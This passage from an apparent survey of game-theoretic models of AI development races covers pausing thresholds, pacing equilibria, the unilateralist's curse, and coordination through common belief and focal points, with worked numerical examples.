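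In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) changed one assumption of the original model and found that the case for secrecy mostly disappears. In the original, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. They gave the weaker side some chance of winning and varied how decisive a small lead is. When information about each other's capabilities is public, rivals that discover a wide gap compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut corners. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

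Whether openness helps in AI would therefore depend on how predictable progress is. Secrecy might be safer if the developer with the most computing power reliably wins the race, but openness should help if breakthroughs come partly by luck.

In both models, somebody always builds the technology, so neither can show when actors would stop. A disaster in these models is also never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which leaves out the main reason worried people give for restraint.

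### Would two states rather both stop?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are in an assurance game over artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. They begin with the usual case for racing, which assumes that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival.

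On those assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy. So anyone who accepts the case for racing should also think racing is extremely dangerous. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a joint race and 0 from holding back alone.

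A state that mildly prefers mutual restraint may still cheat on an agreement. In the three-zone illustration, an actor in the middle zone, at 30%, prefers joint restraint to a joint race but would still cheat. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if states have only this mild preference, but their conclusion also requires that a state have little to gain from racing alone. This is plausible for a state that only wants to survive, since it is already safe if nobody builds ASI. If racing alone were worth 50 in the illustration instead of 100, the middle zone would vanish, and any actor above 10% would keep an agreement that it trusted. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would need a higher estimate of the risk before it stopped being tempted to cheat.

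They also show how a state that takes the danger seriously might race anyway. For example, American officials might see a 10% chance of losing control of an American ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if they don't. They might also think a Chinese ASI would be as bad for them as losing control of their own, whether or not China kept control of it. They would then go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5% would reverse their decision, even if nobody changed their mind about how hard ASI is to control.

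Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before two states would pause. If the winner of the race has cut corners, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its ASI and ruins everyone. A state that pauses to make its ASI safe removes this risk if it wins, but is less likely to win. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival whose ASI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

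*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and *L* is the state's probability of losing if both make the same choice. A higher σ means more uncertainty about the technology, so neither a lead nor a sprint determines the result. A second formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state pauses even if the other races.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic situations:

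- **Preemption.** Both states race. For these equal states, this happens when a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of winning safely.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to, which here means a cost between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause without needing any trust, because the cost is above 8.9.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it. If the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe costs 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard would pause only at a cost of about 3.6 or more.

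Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to win the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more optimistic about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

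Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. On that view, the model implies that governments that accept the 15% figure should stop even without a treaty. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived severity of losing control has been rising, citing open letters, polls, summits and new government institutes since 2023. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory. The model also fixes the probability at 15% and varies only the severity, whereas much of the public dispute is about the probability.

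### Races that unfold over time

In the models so far, each side makes a single choice, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

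A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The firms can race forever, or they can pace themselves, which means advancing together at the speed of safety research. What they do depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous a permanent race would be. The two cutoffs are

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

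If, for example, a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, while safety research advances at half the racing speed, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. Over a ten-year race, these rates give a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster.

If the estimated risk is below 5% a year, the firms cannot keep pacing together. A firm that races gets at least the value of a permanent race, whatever its rival does, and that is worth more than joint pacing.

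When the estimated risk is between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm whose rival always races does best by racing too.

Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader whose rival always races can gain by slowing to the speed of safety research for a while, because the period of safety is worth more than the lead it gives up.

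Even when the hazard is high, a leader may keep racing if AI is already so far ahead of safety research that the leader would lose too much by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms care only about their own profits. Firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of danger.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety research advanced at 80% of the racing speed in the same illustration, the cutoffs would be 2% and 4% a year. Faster research makes racing somewhat safer, but it also reduces the growth a firm gives up by pacing.

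Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between a firm developing a model and its rival finding out, during which the firm can build a lead. In the middle region, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. With profits discounted at 15% a year, their formula gives a maximum delay of about one year when the disaster rate is 5.5% and nearly five years when it is 7%. They suggest that outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by working inside companies.

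This openness differs from the kind Armstrong and colleagues warned about. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, so the information can only help them decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival has sped up and respond, which discourages rivals from speeding up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower AI companies would go under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A loss of control at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime.

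When the three labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on this research, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three labs together would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months, and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Labs acting together would accept one more month of delay if it lowered the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A lab deciding alone would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 because speed improves its chance of winning the market.

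If one lab adopted the 0.06% share by itself, its rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. With two labs, the period lasts 28 months and the risk is 53%, while with four or five it lasts 15 months and the risk is 81%.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published ones. Gan does not expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, since it commits companies to safety audits but does not limit their speed.

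Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% risk, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. But Gan adjusts how strongly the market rewards speed so that racing labs spend 50% in both cases. The comparison therefore can't show whether more worried labs would race less.

### Does a greater danger deter anyone?

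Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that even an enormous potential catastrophe would not slow a race. Two players are deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and in the simplest case the first to deploy gets all of its value. Otherwise, each side suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are

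- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The term containing *D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

If deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe and a catastrophe costs 100, a player prefers to go first when the AI is worth more than 20. But deployment is better than nobody deploying only if the AI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the region extends from 20 to 1,020.

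In Tan's model, a higher probability of catastrophe makes racing less attractive, because the winner gets the prize only if the AI is safe. If the chance of safety falls from 50% to 10%, the AI must be worth more than 100, instead of 20, before a player prefers to go first. Tan's claim that higher catastrophic risk doesn't deter the race applies only to the harm a catastrophe would cause, which cancels out.

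Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from Tan because they assume that the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. In Tan's comparison, if one side holds back, the rival deploys anyway and the danger is exactly the same.

The three-zone illustration, like Tan, assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If the rival races, racing is worth 50(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 20(1 − *p*), so racing is better at any estimate below 100%. Suppose instead that one racer is only half as dangerous as two. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 20(1 − *p*/2), which is better than racing when *p* is above 75%. However, racing alone is also safer, so an actor would gain by cheating on a rival that holds back, whatever the actor's estimate of the risk.

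The assumption that fits AI better probably depends on how close the rivals are. If two developers are both days from deploying similar systems, neither can prevent much danger by waiting, and Tan's comparison is about right. A developer with a longer lead can reduce the danger for as long as the lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up with a paused United States, which suggests that an American pause would provide some safety, but not for long.

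Tan proposes requiring a large deposit from whoever deploys first, to be forfeited if they deploy without a safety certificate. Another proposal is to share the prize. In the original illustration, the two sides get a total of 120(1 − *p*) when only one races. An equal split would give each 60(1 − *p*), and any actor that put the risk above 25% would then do best to hold back whatever its rival did. But the loser would have to trust the winner to share the prize, and by then the winner might be too powerful to force.

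### When the players' estimates differ

At least in their basic form, all the models described here give the players the same view of the danger. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, every team knows how safety translates into risk. Katzke and Futerman give both states the same payoffs, and Fudenberg and Koh and Gan each use one hazard for everyone. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to future work. Tan starts with a shared view and then lets the players disagree.

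In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one optimist is enough to prevent joint pacing, because their argument about the low-risk region requires only that one firm expects to gain more from racing than from pacing. In the illustration with cutoffs of 5% and 10% a year, a firm that estimates the risk at 3% will race even if its rival estimates it at 20%. Because the danger depends on the leader, the worried firm can then reduce it by pausing only while it is ahead.

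A disagreement about probability can also put two states on opposite sides of Roussel and colleagues' threshold. With equal states and the same numbers as before, a state that puts the risk at 15% is willing to pause alongside the other if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times the value of winning. If a second state puts the risk at 1.5%, but would gain just as much speed by racing, its threshold is about 25 times the value of winning. If both states put the harm at 10 times the value of winning, the first wants to pause and the second wants to race.

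Gan's results suggest that a binding rule could survive wide disagreement about the risk. The best common rule makes the period last 69 months if the risk is 75%, and about 48 months, by Gan's formula, if it is 25%. Labs that disagreed this much would argue about the length of the delay, but both would want a period much longer than the 18 months of a race. Voluntary restraint would be less likely to survive. At the racing pace, a lab that puts the risk at 25% thinks a month of delay lowers the accumulated hazard by only 1.7 percentage points. If the market rewarded speed as strongly as in the 75% case, the lab would need a reduction of 8.3 points to hold back voluntarily.

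In Tan's model, each player can believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. This belief adds *D* × (π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of going first, so the cost of catastrophe, *D*, no longer cancels. Suppose each lab thinks that its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If *D* is 100, the added term is 10, enough to cover the whole deployment cost in the earlier example. Each lab would then rather go first than let its rival do so, however little the AI was worth. The worse the labs think a catastrophe would be, the stronger this incentive becomes. By the same formula, a lab that considers its rival's AI safer has a reason to let the rival go first.

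## Models of unilateral action: when one optimist decides for everyone

In most racing models, developers endanger everyone because they want to win. A developer who doesn't care about winning could do the same by underestimating the danger. Suppose five labs could each build the same AI system, and all five want only what is best for humanity. They agree that the system would bring benefits worth 10 if it is safe and do harm worth 100 if it causes a catastrophe, so it is worth building if the risk is below about 9%. Their risk estimates are 5%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 40%. Four labs decide not to build it, but the lab with the 5% estimate goes ahead. The lowest estimate therefore determines the outcome, even though the average is about 18%.

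When any one of several actors can take an action alone, it happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

### How the curse works

In their model, an action has a true value *V* for the common good, which is the same whoever takes it. Leaving things alone is worth 0. None of the *N* actors knows *V*. Each has an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so one actor's mistake gives no clue to another's. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

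1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(−*V*) is the probability that a single actor's error is too small to push its estimate above zero.

Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1, and the actors' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. All five actors hold back only 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%. Each actor is unbiased, as likely to guess too low as too high, but a low guess doesn't prevent another actor from going ahead.

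The size of the disagreement matters here even when the average estimate is correct. If the standard deviation of the estimates is halved, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead falls from 58% to 11%. If it doubles, the chance rises to 84%. This differs from the three-zone illustration of racing, where two actors with very different estimates could still want the same agreement. When anyone can act alone, narrowing the spread makes everyone safer, as long as the estimates converge on the truth rather than a shared mistake.

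Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid for an oil field worth $10 million, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest estimate will average about $11.2 million, so if the companies bid their full estimates, the winner will usually pay too much. Similarly, if an action is worth −1 and five actors' estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 1, the most optimistic actor will on average value it at about +0.2.

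Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Leo Szilard's 1939 attempt to keep fission results secret was similarly vulnerable because any one laboratory could publish. Lewis, Allen and colleagues found in *It Only Takes One* (2024) that people in experiments also usually act alone too often.

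Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the unilateralist's curse to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, which could leave the decision to the least cautious. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence. Only projects able to build a dangerous system count as actors in the model, but their number grows as the technology gets cheaper. The curse is milder when others can undo the action. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose files are already public.

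### When any one actor can veto

When an action requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides for the group. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess Hel promises to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays there. A treaty that needs every signature can fail in the same way. Suppose a treaty is worth +1, and five states judge it with the same kind of errors as before. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so the treaty fails 58% of the time.

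The state most opposed to a treaty to halt AI development is probably the one most optimistic about AI. That state could decide the outcome with no treaty, by building the system, or under a treaty that needs every signature, by refusing to sign and then building it. A unanimity rule would favour caution only if it applied to building the system, because the most worried actor could then block it.

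A treaty could instead take effect without the holdout. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that would ban developing superintelligence. Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, each other's reasonable efforts to prevent development in states outside the treaty. The holdout could no longer block the treaty, but members would still have to stop it from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, although either might risk war to keep the rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

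Economists have studied the same trade-off inside organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* shows that organisations accept more bad projects when each member can approve one alone, and reject more good ones when approval must pass through a hierarchy. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two reviewers who each approve a project with probability *p*. The project goes ahead with probability *p*(2 − *p*) if either can approve it, and *p*² if both must. The table extends the comparison to five actors and some other rules, using the same errors as before.

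| Rule for five actors | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| All must agree | under 0.1% | 42% |

The top row also has a hopeful side, because an action that is good for everyone needs only one actor to take it. Rendall and colleagues call this the flipside of the curse. A state that learned how to keep advanced AI under control could share the method, and others would probably adopt it, since no state wants its rivals to lose control. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A safer design could spread this way if it had few drawbacks for its users. If it slowed them down, they would have the same reasons to reject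 it as they have to cut corners in a race.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act or veto alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to do this.

The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. To do this, they need to know who the other actors are, have time to talk, and be able to safely share what they know. AI developers might have to reveal how to build the system whose safety is in dispute. They might still disagree afterwards, especially if they started from different priors.

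An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, much as a sensible bidder offers less for an oil field than its first estimate of the field's value. The actor supposes that its own decision is the one that matters. Everyone else must then have decided against the action, so its own estimate is the highest and is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the action's true value follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its first estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four actors, this cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but raises the chance that they miss an action worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

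To make this correction, an actor needs a rough idea of how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and it has to expect them to make the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the calculation. An AI developer may also reject the assumption that nothing happens if it holds back. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer that is sure a rival will build the system anyway can likewise overestimate the rival, even if it has judged the system itself carefully.

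The remaining remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because that person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. More realistically, actors could obey existing laws or hold a majority vote. A vote requires them to communicate and the losers to comply. If they cannot communicate, each could imagine how the others would vote, but this requires them to know one another's views. Obeying national law is not enough for AI, because the most optimistic government could still permit what all the others forbid.

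### Selfish actors and shared mistakes

Real developers also want money and power. Suppose each developer would gain a private benefit of 1 from an action worth −1 to everyone, and weighs the two equally. Each developer then goes ahead half the time, and at least one of five goes ahead 97% of the time.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), identifies two ways in which selfish actors can harm the common good. Their interests may conflict with it, or they may overestimate how much they would gain from the action. The second can happen even when their interests align with the common good, as they partly do with AI, since a catastrophe would ruin the builder too. A selfish developer therefore has its own reason to correct a risk estimate that is lower than everyone else's. It has much less reason to respect a vote it loses, so a vote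 among selfish developers would need to be enforced with penalties.

In Tan's model, developers who each think their own AI is safer than their rival's have an extra reason to deploy first. Tan describes the model as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it drops the assumption that the action has the same value whoever takes it. This change weakens the remedies for the curse, because a developer may agree that nobody should build a dangerous system and still make an exception for itself, thinking its own would be less dangerous.

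The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five takes an action worth −1 falls from 58% to 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor. But correlation also makes voting less useful, because developers who all overlooked the same danger could vote unanimously to go ahead. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority wrongly approves the action 11% of the time, up from 3% with independent errors.

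A shared bias towards caution gives only limited protection. If all the actors' estimates are too low by 1 on average, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 11% with five actors and 50% with thirty.

### Has unilateral action mostly been good?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people who defied the majority have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust. Loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and the post argues that the principle of conformity is one more obstacle to progress. One commenter replied that the argument for the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. Slaveholders and Nazis plainly were not, so Tubman and Schindler are poor counterexamples.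 Another argued that the historical record is a poor guide now that a single invention could decide humanity's future. The record would also look favourable regardless, because an action that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

The post accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. It says the potential harms there are widely understood, so well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor problem. However, well-meaning people disagree about the potential harms of AI.

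Bostrom and colleagues raised the historical objection themselves, writing in 2016 that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm if one "backtests" it on history. In the 2013 version, they admitted that it seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They offered two explanations for why acting alone might have turned out well. The first is that people were lucky. Centuries of scientific risk-taking may amount to a single large bet that paid off, in which case people should still follow the principle now. The second is that people used to be too deferential, and the curse helped to offset this. If people are still too deferential, removing only the curse could make things worse. Excessive deference does not look like the AI industry's main problem, since companies compete to release new systems first.

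In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Countries negotiate over pollution until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories. On this view, developers would have less need to distrust their own judgment if regulation worked well, but it would have to work in every country where someone could build a dangerous system.

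The principle could also help the wrong people cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses in a cartel, where society is better off if each boss is quick to leave. A few AI companies that learned to defer to one another could use that habit against the public, so it matters who gets a vote. If only those able to build a system can vote, that excludes anyone who considered it too dangerous to work on, and everyone else who would have to live with the result. A wider vote would include them, but they may not know enough to judge the danger, and some of the information they would need may be too dangerous to publish.

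## Models of agreement: common knowledge, focal points and conditional rules

A group can vote on whether to build a dangerous system, but the vote achieves little unless each member expects the others to respect it. Similarly, two developers who are privately worried about the risk may still race if neither is sure the other will hold back.

### How confident an actor must be

In the three-zone illustration of racing, a developer that puts the risk at 60% gets 45 points if both sides hold back, 40 if it races alone, 20 if both race and 8 if only its rival races. Let *q* be the probability it gives to its rival holding back. On average, it expects

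- from holding back: 45*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 + 37*q*
- from racing: 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 20*q*

Holding back is better when 17*q* is more than 12, so the developer needs to be at least 71% confident in its rival.

Suppose two developers both put the risk at 60%, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at 5% and will race regardless. Each is at most 50% confident that the other will hold back, so both race. They get 20 points each when they could have had 45. They could do better by learning more about each other's views, even if they learned nothing new about AI.

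The same calculation for other risk estimates gives these thresholds:

| Risk estimate | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 65% | 51% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 8% |

A developer that thinks catastrophe is more likely needs less trust in its rival to hold back, because a catastrophe would probably wipe out whatever it gained by racing. A developer that is 50% confident its rival will hold back would therefore do the same if it put the risk of catastrophe at 70%, but not at 60%.

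### When messages get lost

Developers may still fail to coordinate even if they tell each other what they think. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes an old puzzle that shows why. Two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy only by attacking together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends an order to attack, but wants confirmation that it arrived. The second then wants to know that the confirmation arrived. If neither will accept any chance of attacking alone, no number of messages is enough.

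In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his "electronic mail game" that a small chance of error can prevent coordination even when the parties, unlike the generals, don't demand certainty. Here is a version with AI labs.

Lab A runs a safety test. There is a 10% chance that the result is reassuring, in which case the true risk is 5% and Lab A will race. Otherwise the result is alarming and the risk is 60%. After an alarming result, Lab A's computer automatically emails Lab B. Lab B's computer automatically confirms, Lab A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

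1. If Lab B receives nothing, it thinks there is a 92% chance that the test was reassuring, so it races.
2. If Lab A sends an email and hears nothing back, either its email or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case Lab B is racing. Lab A is less than 50% confident that Lab B will hold back. It needs 71%, so it races.
3. If Lab B receives the first email but no answer to its confirmation, it knows that the danger is high. But its confirmation probably got lost, in which case Lab A is racing, so Lab B races too.

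The same reasoning applies however long the exchange lasts. After twenty emails, both labs know the risk is 60%, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet both race.

The labs can coordinate better without confirmations, even though that system looks worse. Suppose Lab A sends one email and nobody confirms anything. Lab A is 99% sure that the email arrived, which is well above 71%, so it can hold back. If Lab B receives the email, it can expect Lab A to hold back, so it can hold back too. Confirmations cause trouble because once the labs expect them, a missing one is a reason for doubt. Morris and Shin write that generals would be "exceptionally foolish" to rely on a system with confirmations.

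Real negotiators may not be able to choose a better one. *Faulty Communication* shows that the breakdown also occurs with more realistic timing, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. AI companies and governments often meet in pairs or small groups, so each can be unsure what those who were absent have heard.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, developed the concept of common *p*-belief, which explains why one email can do better than twenty. Something is common *p*-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least *p*, is at least that confident that the others do too, and so on without end. Here *p* is a level of confidence, not a risk estimate. The single email, if it arrives, creates common 99%-belief that the test was alarming, whereas the long exchange never creates common *p*-belief at any level of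 50% or more.

An agreement that each side would strictly prefer to keep under common knowledge can also hold under common *p*-belief for some *p* below 100%. In the labs' case, 71% is enough, provided their remaining doubts are about each other and not about the test. So a clear public statement can work even if it falls slightly short of creating common knowledge.

Morris and Shin also show that the generals could nearly always attack together if they had to follow orders fixed in advance. Coordination breaks down because each general is free to reconsider when a reply doesn't come. A binding contract would remove that freedom. A higher risk estimate could also help. If an alarming test meant a risk of 70%, Lab A would need only 38% confidence to hold back, and it has almost 50% even when it hears nothing.

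Even reliable messages can fail to coordinate the generals if nobody knows exactly when they arrive. Without a shared clock, each general waits until the other has probably started, so neither ever starts. AI labs can avoid this problem by naming a date.

### When each lab makes its own estimate

The electronic mail game depends on a peculiar way of communicating. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) found the same fragility in a much more ordinary situation, where each player has a slightly inaccurate view of the facts. They called such situations global games.

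In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) describe two people who are each deciding whether to invest. Each gets θ if both invest, a lone investor gets θ − 1, and anyone who stays out gets 0. If both know that θ is 0.3, they can settle on either investing or staying out, though both do better by investing. But if each sees θ with a small random error and knows that the other does too, the only strategy that survives is to invest when one's own reading is above 0.5. When θ is 0.3, both then almost certainly stay out, however small the errors are.

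The cutoff of 0.5 is the point at which investing becomes worthwhile for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out. In a symmetric game like this one, game theorists call the better option under that belief risk dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two options each, players choose the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink towards zero.

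In the three-zone illustration, a lab that is 50% confident its rival will hold back does so itself only if it puts the risk above about 65%. At 60%, small private doubts therefore lead both labs to race. Labs that put the risk below 55% race whatever they expect their rival to do. A lab at 56% would hold back only if it were 93% confident that its rival would too. But if each lab's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, there is a 36% chance that the rival is below 55% and will race, so the lab at 56% races too. A lab slightly above 56% must then allow for a rival at 56% that races, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to about 65%.

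Above 65%, both outcomes remain possible in the illustration. In the investment example, people invest whatever the other does if θ is above 1, which starts a second chain of reasoning that works down from high values of θ. The illustration has no level of worry at which a lab would pause regardless of its rival, because racing is always better against a rival that races. If a pause by one lab alone reduced the danger enough, a very worried lab would pause whatever its rival did. Less worried labs could then count on very worried ones to pause, and small doubts would favour restraint above the cutoff.

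Public information can influence behaviour more than its content alone would justify, because each player also learns what the others have heard. Morris and Shin cite as evidence Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer there than for smaller audiences, and Chwe found that those paying this premium sell goods that people want more if others buy them, such as computers and beer but not batteries. In AI, a published test result could change behaviour more than the same result sent privately to every lab. Publication could also reduce caution, since a reassuring public report might lead a worried lab to race because it expects its rivals to relax.

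If public information is precise enough compared with private information, the cutoff no longer determines the outcome, and two labs at 60% could again choose either restraint or racing. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge this as a criticism of the theory, since markets and other institutions constantly produce public information. The theory is better at showing how private doubts can destroy an agreement than at predicting what AI companies will do.

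### Focal points and bright lines

Two labs that trust each other still have to choose an agreement. They may both prefer any of several limits to none but disagree about which is best. In the book that introduced focal points, Schelling reports small, informal experiments on how people choose when they cannot talk to each other.

In one experiment, two players each claimed a share of $100, and got nothing if their claims added up to more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In another, two players had to both choose heads or both choose tails. One player earned $3 for matching on heads and $2 for matching on tails, and the other earned the reverse. Around 70% of the players in each role chose heads, even though one role earned less from it. Heads is the usual first choice, and neither player could gain by choosing something the other did not expect.

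A focal point also has to be unique. Players acting as rival army commanders had to divide a map without overlapping or leaving a gap. More than 60% drew their line along the only river. There was more than one road, so players couldn't tell which road the other would pick.

Schelling argues that focal points still matter when people can negotiate openly. Each side would often rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so a negotiator needs to justify stopping at any particular point. If the point is prominent, the negotiator can ask, "If not here, where?" Someone who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can plausibly stop there, but someone who retreats to 49% will seem ready to keep going.

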